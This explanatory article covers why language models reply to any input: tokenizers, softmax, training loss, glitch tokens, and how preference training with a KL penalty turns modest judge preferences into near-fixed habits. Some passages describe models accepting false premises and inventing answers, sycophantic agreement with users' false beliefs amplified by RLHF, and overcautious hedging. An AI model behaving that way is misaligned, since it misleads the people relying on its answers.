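# Why language models try to help with any input, and why their reactions to malformed prompts look human

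## What does a language model do with input that an ordinary program would reject?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers also build the models into ordinary software, where they sort support tickets, pull names out of documents or pick the next step in a longer job. An ordinary program that cannot parse its input stops and reports an error, but a language model given bad input nearly always writes a reply. The reply tends to read as if a person were doing their best with a puzzling message.

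Python's `strptime` function turns text into a date, using a pattern the programmer supplies, such as day/month/year. The string "asdkfj qweptz 88 // null" does not fit that pattern. According to the Python documentation's *datetime* page, the function raises a `ValueError` for such a string instead of returning a date, and the program halts unless someone has written code for that case.

Now suppose the same string, which names no product, goes to a language model with the instruction to sort product names into five categories: electronics, clothing, kitchen, toys and garden. The model will usually return a category anyway, perhaps "electronics", or else reply politely that the string does not look like a product name. (This illustrates a familiar pattern and is not a measured result. Another model or a differently worded instruction might give something else.) The polite reply would suit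 a shopper in a chat window. A program that files products by category can't use that reply, but it can at least detect that the reply is not one of the five categories. If the model returns "electronics", the program accepts it as a valid category and continues, which is a silent failure because the result is wrong but looks right and raises no error.

### What reaches the model

Before the model runs, ordinary code splits the text into tokens. A token is a short chunk of text, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment or a single character, and each token has a number. "Garden" may well be one token, while "qweptz" would probably be split into several.

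The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it starts to write. In a chat product, it usually opens with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out how the model should act, and it also includes the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. In the product example, the system prompt would contain the instruction and the five categories, and the nonsense string would be the user's turn.

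A chat template joins these pieces into one sequence. The developer's code stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant). The template writes them out in order, with special marker tokens to show who is speaking, and usually ends with the marker that opens an assistant's turn. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, explains that chat models, like every other model of this type, "continue a sequence of tokens". If the developer leaves out the final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

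According to the guide, a developer who uses the wrong markers for a particular model gets drastically worse replies but no error, while one who switches on two incompatible options in the template code gets an error immediately. This is because the model continues any sequence it receives, whereas the code around it has rules about its input. The provider's server also has rules, and may reject a message that is too long.

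Developers make a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train it to predict what comes next in a very large collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. The resulting base model can already take one side of a conversation if the prompt looks like a transcript. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to write a dialogue between a human and a character called the Assistant, put the user's request in the human's turn, and let the model complete the Assistant's turn. One early prompt of this kind began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully.

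Post-training is all the training that follows the base model and shapes its replies to users. Developers train the model on dialogues to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, distinguish the model, which predicts text, from the Assistant, the character whose lines it predicts. Neither pre-training nor post-training gives the model anything like a list of valid inputs.

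### Kinds of bad input

"Bad input" covers several different things, and people who study the subject do not always mean the same one. Five kinds matter here.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | Text with errors, such as typos, from which a reader can still recover the request | "waht is teh captial of Austrlia" |
| Gibberish | Text that carries no recoverable request | "sshdhdh" |
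| Empty or truncated message | Nothing at all, or text that breaks off too early | "Please translate this paragraph into French:" |
| Underspecified request | A readable request that leaves out something needed to answer it, or that has several reasonable readings | "Make it better" |
| Incoherent question | A grammatical question with no valid answer, because its premise is meaningless or false | "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" |

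Published classifications divide faulty input differently. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sorts some 14,700 faulty prompts, created largely with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, into language errors, incomplete information, factual errors and logical errors. The language errors (grammar, punctuation, spelling) are noisy input. The incomplete prompts, which lack details such as a person, place or date, are underspecified requests, and most of the rest would count as incoherent questions. *MMPCBench* (2026), a test for models that accept both images and text, distinguishes unclear intent, missing premises and contradictory premises. Its contradictions include text that conflicts with the accompanying image.

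*Mis-prompt* has no category for gibberish, which is reasonable in a study of how models correct their users, since gibberish contains nothing to correct. But anyone who builds software around a model will eventually encounter it, whether from a broken file conversion or a user typing at random.

These kinds of input are worth separating because a competent person would treat them differently. The right way to handle noisy input is to correct it silently and answer it. A librarian who reads "waht is teh captial of Austrlia" says "Canberra". Complaining about the spelling would be rude, and asking what the visitor meant would waste time.

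Gibberish gives the reader nothing to correct. People ordinarily respond by signaling that the message did not get through, and the way they do this seems to be much the same everywhere. *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* (2013) lists interjections from thirty-one languages that have the same function as the English "huh?" and roughly the same form. The sender then tries again. Linguists call this exchange other-initiated repair, and *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015) reports that its basic structure was the same in twelve languages from five continents.

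"Huh?" is the least specific way to ask a speaker for clarification. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* (2024), a study of Vietnamese conversation, revisits five formats that earlier researchers distinguished in English. Besides "huh?", a listener can ask "who?" or "when?", repeat part of what the speaker said, repeat part of it with a question word attached, or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("You mean the Tuesday meeting?"). The formats differ, among other things, in how precisely they locate the problem for the speaker. So a person who gets a truncated message says that the paragraph is missing and asks for it, rather than saying "huh?".

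Underspecified requests are harder, because asking and guessing can both be right. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example "Make it better", with neither context nor criteria. An editor who has only one draft to work on and knows its author well might start cutting, but one who has never met the author should ask what is wrong with it. The choice depends largely on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause and how easily someone could undo it.

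The right response to an incoherent question is an objection. The Hugging Face guide puts the helicopter question to Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, with a system prompt to respond in the style of a pirate. The model objected that helicopters are flying machines and not food, but still gave a reasonable answer, "none at all".

That premise is absurd, but others take knowledge to catch. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was told that Ortegal, a district in north-western Spain, has three municipalities, given the name of one, and asked for the other two. Ortegal has four, but the model went along with the premise and supplied two names, one of which is not a municipality of Ortegal. A local would have corrected the question, and a stranger should have admitted to not knowing, though the error is hard for a stranger to spot because nothing in the wording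 looks wrong.

A parser doesn't distinguish between a typo, an impossible date and gibberish. With a suitable pattern for each, `strptime` will raise the same `ValueError` for "12 Mrach 2024", "31/02/2024" and "asdkfj qweptz 88 // null". A human clerk would correct the first, ask about the second and return the third. A language model can in principle do the same, which is a large part of its appeal.

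### The contract that is missing

The `ValueError` is part of what programmers call a contract. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, illustrates the idea with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. In software, the client is the code that makes a request, and the courier is the routine that carries it out. The client's obligations are the precondition, and the courier's are the postcondition.

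A contract also determines whether a bug is in the caller or the routine. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, and the routine does not have to satisfy the postcondition. If the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the bug is in the routine. When a developer has switched on the checks, either violation raises an exception, which is an error that interrupts the program. Developers commonly document the error too, as Python's developers do for dates, although Meyer does not require it. The contract then states which inputs are valid and defines an error for the rest.

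A routine's designer decides how much it should accept. Meyer calls a routine with a strong precondition "demanding" and one with a weak precondition "tolerant". He generally favours demanding routines, because each can then do one well-defined job. A language model is at the tolerant extreme. It has no precondition, which Meyer writes as a precondition of True, so every input is valid.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this analysis to programs that call a model. It starts from the standard notation {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before command C runs, condition Q should hold afterwards. For the date parser, P is that the string fits the pattern, and Q is that the result is the date the string names. When a model does the work, C becomes M(π(x)), where the program puts its data x into a prompt template π and the model M answers.

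In the product example, P is True, and the Q the developer wants is that the reply is the correct category. But nothing in the model guarantees Q. Weng and colleagues write that the postcondition of a call to a language model "never holds by construction". It holds only where the program around the model checks it. They examined 496 such calls in 40 open-source systems, and only 5.3 percent satisfied the whole contract that their job required.

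Developers can restore part of the contract by checking the model's output. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) gives the example of a function that takes a support ticket and returns a short summary and a severity of P1, P2 or P3. A parser checks the model's reply against that format and repairs it where it can. But the input only has to be a string, so "asdkfj qweptz 88 // null" is valid. The output format also has no value for "this is not a ticket", so any reply that fits it will assign the nonsense a severity.

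A language model has no error of its own for input that makes no sense. Engineers have argued about the gains and losses of tolerant software since the early internet, when the rule was to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Thomson and Schinazi (2023) note in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, that some readings of this rule went as far as processing a faulty message according to what the sender probably meant. A chat model does roughly the same with a faulty prompt.

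Thomson and Schinazi grant that flexibility can help where people write the input themselves, especially people who are not experts, as with HTML, the language of web pages. They are much less keen on flexibility between machines. If receivers silently accept faulty messages, nobody has a reason to fix the senders, the faults become entrenched, and every later program has to cope with them. Python's date function, `strptime`, has a similar problem on a smaller scale. When a programmer's pattern has a day and a month but no year, it fills in a default year that is not a leap year. This causes no problem until somebody enters 29 February. Python now warns about such patterns, and later versions may raise an error.

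But these guesses were very limited. The default year is the same every time, and a programmer can look it up. Thomson and Schinazi themselves distinguish a format that allows many variations under precise rules from one that leaves each receiver to work out what to do, and they distrust the latter. A language model has no such rules to look up. A developer who wants to know what the product sorter will do with "asdkfj qweptz 88 // null" has to run it, and may get a different answer the next time.

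## Why does a model have a reply to every string?

The product sorter replies to "asdkfj qweptz 88 // null" because every step that produces the reply works on any text, whether or not it makes sense. Those steps are a tokenizer, a neural network and a short piece of code that picks each next token.

### Every string has an encoding

A tokenizer that worked from a fixed list of words would have no token for "qweptz". A byte-level tokenizer avoids this problem by first converting the text into bytes, the units in which computers store it. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) describes this as the standard way to let a model take in characters of any script. If the vocabulary (the full list of the model's tokens) includes a token for each of the 256 possible byte values, the tokenizer can spell out any string byte by byte.

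Spelling everything out would make very long sequences, so most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Before developers train the model, they run a program over a large body of text to find neighbouring pieces that often occur together and merge each such pair into a new token. The tokenizer later applies these merges in a fixed order until no more apply, so a common word usually needs only one token and "qweptz" needs several. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens.

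Several token sequences can spell the same text. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for "aaaa", but its tokens for "a", "aa" and "aaa" can also be combined to spell it. The tokenizer always returns the same sequence for a given text, so the others normally don't reach the model.

### Every set of scores becomes a set of probabilities

The network takes the token sequence and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

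pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets a positive probability. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and −1. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (with rounding). If every score drops by 10, to −8, −9 and −11, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The output can therefore be the same whether every possible next token scores badly or every one scores well. The model can express "none of the above" only through a token that begins a reply with that meaning.

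The surrounding code then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The random draw is one reason the sorter may return "electronics" today and "toys" tomorrow. Some developers always take the most probable token instead, and many discard the least likely ones before the draw, but at least one token normally remains. The loop stops when the code draws the end token, which is an entry in the vocabulary like any other, or when the reply reaches a length limit. If the code draws the end token first, the reply is empty, which is the closest a model gets to not replying and isn't an error either.

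Even an untrained model would produce output for any string. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) note in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that untrained models, as developers now set them up, give roughly equal probability to every token. An untrained model with the 128,256-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, would respond to both gibberish and a clear question with a jumble of tokens. Training changes which replies are likely.

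A model's next-token probabilities don't measure whether the prompt made sense. A model could be nearly certain how to begin a reply to "sshdhdh" ("It looks like…") and quite uncertain how to begin a poem that someone has clearly asked for. Looking for flat probabilities, where no token stands out, will therefore only sometimes help a developer spot bad input.

Real errors come from the software around the model. Regardless of what the text means, the provider's server rejects a message that is too long, or a request that is badly formatted or missing a password.

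A refusal by the server can look like a model rejecting its input. In July 2026, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, described sending Claude Opus 5 the unfinished title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" twelve times. Every call returned the stop reason "refusal" and no visible text. In some refused calls, though, the usage record showed 45 to 70 output tokens while the visible reply was a single "#", so the model had written a reply and software further along had withheld it.

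### Why predicting human text teaches repair

Word salad turns into sensible replies because of the training loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For a text of N tokens, t₁ to tN, the average loss is:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

At each position, the model gives some probability to the token that came next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The untrained Llama-sized network would have an average loss of about 11.8, the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, step by step, to bring the average down.

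This formula has no term for grammar or spelling, so a misspelt forum post and the reply underneath it contribute to the sum in the same way as an edited encyclopedia article. For example, a post might read "my labtop wont tunr on, light is on but scren black", followed by the reply "Try plugging in an external monitor." To give that reply a high probability, the network has to interpret "labtop" and "scren" in roughly the same way as the correct spellings. A network that couldn't interpret the misspelt words would spread its probability over replies on many different topics, and its loss would be higher. Training therefore favours a network that recovers the meaning, even though nobody has programmed a spell-checker.

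Marks and colleagues make the related point that predicting any forum thread requires a model of the participants, including their goals and writing styles. Someone who has already made three typos will probably make a fourth, so if the post about the laptop breaks off halfway, the most likely continuation has more typos in it. The most likely reply from somebody else addresses the laptop. Predicting both well requires keeping track of who is writing as well as what they meant.

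This argument is based on the loss and the kind of text in the corpus. We can't infer from it how many such exchanges a corpus contains or how many a model needs. How well models handle typos has to be tested by experiment.

### An analogy: the noisy channel

Engineers have long treated a garbled message as the output of a noisy channel. The channel corrupts the original message, and the receiver works out what the original most likely was. This is only an analogy for what a language model does, but it shows why repair works so well on typos and fails on gibberish.

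Someone who types "convert 100 F to X" plausibly meant C, for Celsius, or K, for kelvin. Far more people want Celsius, so before looking at the last letter, a receiver might assign prior probabilities of 0.95 to C and 0.05 to K. The receiver also needs the likelihoods, the chance that someone who meant each letter would type X. On an English keyboard X is next to C and far from K, so this example uses 0.01 for C and 0.0001 for K. (All these numbers are invented.) Under Bayes' rule, the receiver multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of the products. This gives the posterior, the probability of each reading once the receiver has seen the message.

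| Message | Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "convert 100 F to X" | C | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.9995 |
| "convert 100 F to X" | K | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |
| Gibberish | First | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.91 |
| Gibberish | Second | 0.5 | 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.09 |

The context and the keyboard layout both suggest that the user meant Celsius, and together they leave almost no doubt. The sensible reply is "about 37.8 °C", and asking which unit the user meant would be a nuisance.

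Now suppose the message is gibberish, and the receiver considers two equally likely readings. Someone who meant the first would type this string once in a trillion times, and someone who meant the second, once in ten trillion. Both readings explain the string very poorly, but the first makes it ten times more likely than the second does, so after the division the first has a posterior of 0.91. Anybody who saw only that figure would think the receiver had understood the message fairly well.

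The sum of the products is about 17 billion times smaller for the gibberish than for the temperature request. That gap was the warning, and dividing by the sum removes it. Softmax also divides by a sum when it turns scores into probabilities, which is why lowering all three scores by 10 left the probabilities unchanged.

The signal survives if "this person hit keys at random" is among the readings. Suppose the gibberish was "qweptz" and random typing has a prior of only 0.01, with the two original readings sharing the rest. Random typing produces a given string of six letters with a probability of about one in 309 million. That is far higher than one in a trillion, so random typing has a posterior of 0.98, and a receiver with this third reading would say "what?".

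A language model's replies behave somewhat as if it weighed possible readings of the input by Bayes' rule, although it doesn't list readings and multiply out their probabilities, and its internal computation may look nothing like that rule. It will reply "That does not look like a product name" instead of "electronics" only if training has made such a reply likely after nonsense. People do write "what?" under incomprehensible posts, so the corpus contains some examples to learn from. An instruction to answer with one of five categories makes the model more likely to name a category anyway.

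### A continuation need not be an answer

A base model often continues a message with something other than a reply, though the examples so far have assumed a reply. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compared GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, a version that the company had post-trained. It reports that when given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 continued with four more requests: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and similarly worded ones about the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began, "People went to the moon, and they took…".

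GPT-3's continuation is useless to the person asking, but it is a reasonable prediction, because a web page that contains such a sentence could easily be a list of writing exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random web page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely.

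The request was clear, but GPT-3 had trouble because the prompt did not establish that a second person was about to answer. A transcript with a turn for the Assistant supplies that information.

A recent model can still show something like the older behaviour when the prompt contains very little information. Austin's Nerdy Things sent Claude Opus 5 a message of three dashes, with no system prompt. The model wrote a whole document, such as a short story or a research log, in seven to ten of every twelve calls to Anthropic's own service, depending on the settings. Ten identical calls to another service returned between 17 and 4,867 tokens each. Three dashes on a line make a horizontal rule in Markdown, a common notation for formatting plain text. Two dashes don't, and the model replied to two dashes by saying that the message looked empty.

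The clearest sign that the model was continuing the user's text came when the blogger sent a variant with three dashes and then the line "layout: post", which often starts the settings block at the top of a blog file. Some replies opened with "_id:" or "_title:", turning the user's last word into "post_id:" or "post_title:". Ordinary prose did not have this effect. When the message was "The quick brown fo", the model said in all twelve replies that it seemed to have been cut off.

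A one-line system prompt stating that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced the documents to none in 24 calls. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" was not enough. With that prompt and step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model still produced documents in nine of twelve calls. The longer prompt presumably works because it makes it more likely that the setting is a conversation, with a person waiting for a reply.

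These samples are small and come from an informal study in which Claude itself ran the tests, but other people found much the same thing. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post, used the words "see the below" followed by a dash and concluded that the model was acting "like a base model" and completing an unfinished prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the output often contained the Assistant's turns of phrase. Some commenters could not reproduce the effect on Anthropic's chat site, and one thought the company had already fixed it there. Pollak's *What Claude saw below* found the effect largely confined to Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

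### Tokens that training barely touched

A randomly typed string like "Qweptz" is unfamiliar as a whole, but it probably splits into fragments that appear in thousands of other words in the model's training data. A rarer problem is a single token that barely appeared in training, which researchers call an under-trained or glitch token.

Glitch tokens exist because developers build the vocabulary before they train the network, and sometimes use different text for each. The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts when the token appears in the corpus. If a string was common in the vocabulary text but rare in the training text, it has its own token, but training has hardly adjusted its embedding. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), glitch tokens arise because they occur too rarely to form stable embeddings. The network still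 computes scores from these embeddings, and softmax still turns the scores into probabilities.

*GlitchMiner* (2024) recounts that "SolidGoldMagikarp" brought such tokens to wide attention. Willison describes a similar case in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. When a user asked GPT-4 to repeat "davidjl" with a space in front, it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The string has its own token, perhaps because a Reddit user with nearly that name had posted more than 163,000 times in a forum devoted to counting.

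*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) examined three real-world datasets totaling over 700 million tokens and classed more than 2 percent of those tokens as glitch tokens for the models it studied.

The problem persists in newer models. Tang and colleagues tested ten models, several of them from 2026, by asking each one to repeat, spell, and count the characters of every token in its vocabulary. On average, the models failed at least one of the three tests on 14.88 percent of their tokens. The failure rate ranged from 11.86 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the recent models, to 19.5 percent for an older Mistral model with the smallest vocabulary.

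These figures overstate how many tokens are under-trained, because a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. If repetition is the only test, failures across the ten models drop from 265,098 to 146,079. Even a failure to repeat a string does not prove that its token was rare in training.

Tang and colleagues' proposed repair is better evidence that the token often causes the failure. Several token sequences can spell the same text, so whenever a known glitch token appears in the input, their software replaces it with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. This fixed 85 percent of the failures. In one example, the model had described "fortawesome", an icon library, as a game about building forts, and after the swap it answered correctly.

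Removing the bad tokens from the tokenizer works less well. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, probably because it nearly always occurs inside "Infrastructure", which has its own token. But the tokenizer builds the longer token from the shorter one. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that makes "rastructure", "Infrastructure" split into three pieces and failed the tests too. Deleting all such merges left the model with more failing tokens than before.

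Developers can also avoid some of the problem when they design the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two Indian-language tokenizers that shared 90 percent of their vocabulary. One filled the rest with more word fragments, as usual, and the other with multi-word phrases. A small Llama model had far fewer under-trained tokens with the phrases. The paper judged this by how closely each token's embedding resembled those of dummy tokens that never appeared in training.

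For closed models the evidence is thinner, because outsiders cannot inspect the embeddings. Tang and colleagues cite a bug report of GPT-6 repeating a token endlessly, which could have other causes. They also cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, but that post is about the model continuing unfinished prompts, and the dashes and everyday words that trigger this are not rare in training text.

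## How does preference training turn continuations into attempts to help?

When asked to explain the moon landing, GPT-3 only added more requests. InstructGPT gave an explanation because OpenAI had trained it further on replies and judgements from about 40 contractors, called labelers. Newer models have long since replaced InstructGPT, which dates from 2022, but Ouyang and colleagues published the sizes of its datasets, its training objective and part of the labelers' instructions. Readers can therefore follow step by step how a predictor of web pages became an assistant that attempts almost any request.

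### From demonstrations to rewards

OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning. Labelers wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict those replies token by token. The loss works as it does in pre-training, but in this dataset a request is always followed by a reply that tries to carry it out. Labelers also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts, because users rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

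Next, OpenAI collected preference data, which records which of several replies a judge preferred. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, the reward. For a pair in which a labeler preferred reply A to reply B, the loss is:

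loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a labeler prefers A. A difference of 0 corresponds to 50 percent, 1 to about 73 percent and 2 to about 88 percent. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model.

The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts. The model wrote a reply, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each exchange ended after one reply, so the reward model scored any clarifying question before anyone could answer it.

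A model trained on the reward alone could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. The objective was to maximise the average of:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, π(y|x) is the probability of that reply under the model in training, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the supervised reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets the size of the penalty, and OpenAI used 0.02. The final InstructGPT objective also had a term for predicting ordinary pre-training text, which limited how much the model's scores fell on standard language tests.

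Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, in about 85 percent of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. OpenAI estimated that this training took under 2 percent of the compute and data used in pre-training, and suggested that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This seems right for bad input, since a base model can already make sense of misspelt text, and post-training teaches it to use that ability to help the user.

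### What OpenAI told its labelers

OpenAI asked its labelers to do their best to infer what the user wanted from each prompt, and to "skip inputs where the task is very unclear". Ouyang and colleagues also reprint part of the instructions for the final evaluations. (OpenAI revised its instructions over the course of the project, so labelers may have read somewhat different ones while they produced the training data.)

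These instructions define a helpful reply as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. One example is "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". If an instruction is too confusing, a helpful reply asks for clarification and explains what is confusing. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful reply rejects the premise. In borderline cases, labelers had to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

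On paper, OpenAI wanted roughly what a competent clerk would do with each kind of bad input, but its priorities during training favoured trying to help. OpenAI had labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. The customer assistant standard also favoured trying to help, since few people who contact a customer assistant hope to hear that their message makes no sense.

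The labelers were judging other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user meant. Suppose a user writes "Make it shorter" above a contract, wanting fewer clauses, and the model only tightens the wording. A labeler who sees a neat, shorter contract may well rank that reply first. Training then rewards the reply that looks like a good guess to a third party who, like the model, cannot ask the user.

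The instruction to skip very unclear inputs kept the least intelligible prompts out of the demonstrations and rankings. Some vague ones remained, and labelers marked 7.9 percent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels, so no labeler could skip the unclear ones. Ouyang and colleagues describe filtering these prompts for personal information, near-duplicates and length, but not for clarity, so some gibberish may have been included. The reward model that scored the replies had learned only from prompts a labeler considered clear enough to judge. InstructGPT's behaviour on gibberish is therefore largely a generalisation from readable requests.

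Such generalisation can work well. More than 96 percent of the training data was in English. InstructGPT could still write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, although it sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. It also answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3 did.

InstructGPT handled questions with false premises less well. Asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, and that some experts believed the sock helped the brain come out of its altered state. GPT-3 had also accepted the premise, in a mock-Zen dialogue about the taste of enlightenment. Training made the answer look like a helpful overview, though it was still nonsense. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the training set contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to object.

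They also report the opposite fault. InstructGPT claimed that nobody could accurately predict what would happen to a pumpkin hit at high speed by a cannonball, though the pumpkin would very likely explode. OpenAI had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues think that labelers therefore favoured hedged replies and that the reward model picked this up. (They chose both prompts to illustrate faults, so the examples don't show how common either fault was.)

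### From a 70 percent preference to a 99 percent habit

A fairly weak preference among judges can become a nearly fixed habit in the model. The following example is illustrative. Suppose a model has two possible replies to some puzzling prompt. It can attempt an answer, or it can give a non-answer such as "I can't tell what you mean". Judges who compare the two prefer the attempt 70 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ of the reward gap must equal 0.7, so the gap is:

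r(attempt) − r(non-answer) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The remaining problem is to find the probabilities that maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. For one fixed prompt, take the derivative of the objective with respect to the probability of each reply, add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

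r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy, which is the best set of reply probabilities:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

Under the optimal policy, each reply's probability is its probability in the reference model multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to one.

If the reference model attempts an answer half the time and β is 0.2, the odds of an attempt become exp(0.847/0.2), or about 69 to 1. The trained model would attempt an answer about 98.6 percent of the time, even though judges preferred the non-answer in three out of ten comparisons.

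The amplification comes from dividing by β. The factor exp(gap/β) equals 0.7/0.3 raised to the power 1/β, so a β of 0.2 raises the judges' odds to the fifth power. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this for any preference between two replies and describes exponents of 10 and even 100. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

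| β | Power | Share of attempts | Share of non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT's value) | 50 | nearly 100% | about 1 in 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it reproduces the judges' 70 percent only when β is exactly 1. With no penalty (β = 0), the optimal model always gives the majority's choice, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls "preference collapse".

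Preference training can make attempts common even when the reference model rarely makes them. If the reference model gave non-answers 90 percent of the time, a β of 0.2 would still bring attempts to about 88 percent. The judges' preferences determine whether attempts become more or less common. If judges preferred the non-answer 70 percent of the time, the same calculation would reduce attempts from 50 percent to 1.4 percent.

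Both attempts and non-answers vary in quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general condition for any behaviour that a reply either has or lacks. Training makes the behaviour more common if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among replies that have it than among those that don't. Because the exponential gives very high rewards extra weight, a few brilliant guesses can make attempts more common even when the typical attempt scores worse than a non-answer. If the reference model already does one thing nearly always, training can shift its behaviour only a little. The paper studies agreement with users' false beliefs. In its experiments, gaps in reward were common and caused the model's behaviour to drift in every configuration tested.

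They also analyse a simpler use of the reward model, in which developers leave the language model unchanged, draw several replies and keep the one with the highest score. In the two-reply example, an attempt to help wins whenever at least one is drawn. If the two replies are equally likely at the start, six draws include an attempt 98.4 percent of the time. Attempts would win just as often if judges preferred them only 51 percent of the time.

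### Why real training need not reach the optimum

The formula assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately and exactly. A real network uses the same internal numbers for all prompts, so an update that improves a recipe can also change the reply to "sshdhdh". PPO works in small steps, and developers stop it after a limited number. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the optimum only near the end of a long enough run, and only if the network is flexible enough. A short run may leave the model closer to where it started.

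But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training can also go too far when rewards only mark a reply as valid or invalid. It predicts qualitatively that when β is small and the network cannot represent the optimum, training tends towards a few valid replies, and the model loses the variety that the KL penalty was meant to protect.

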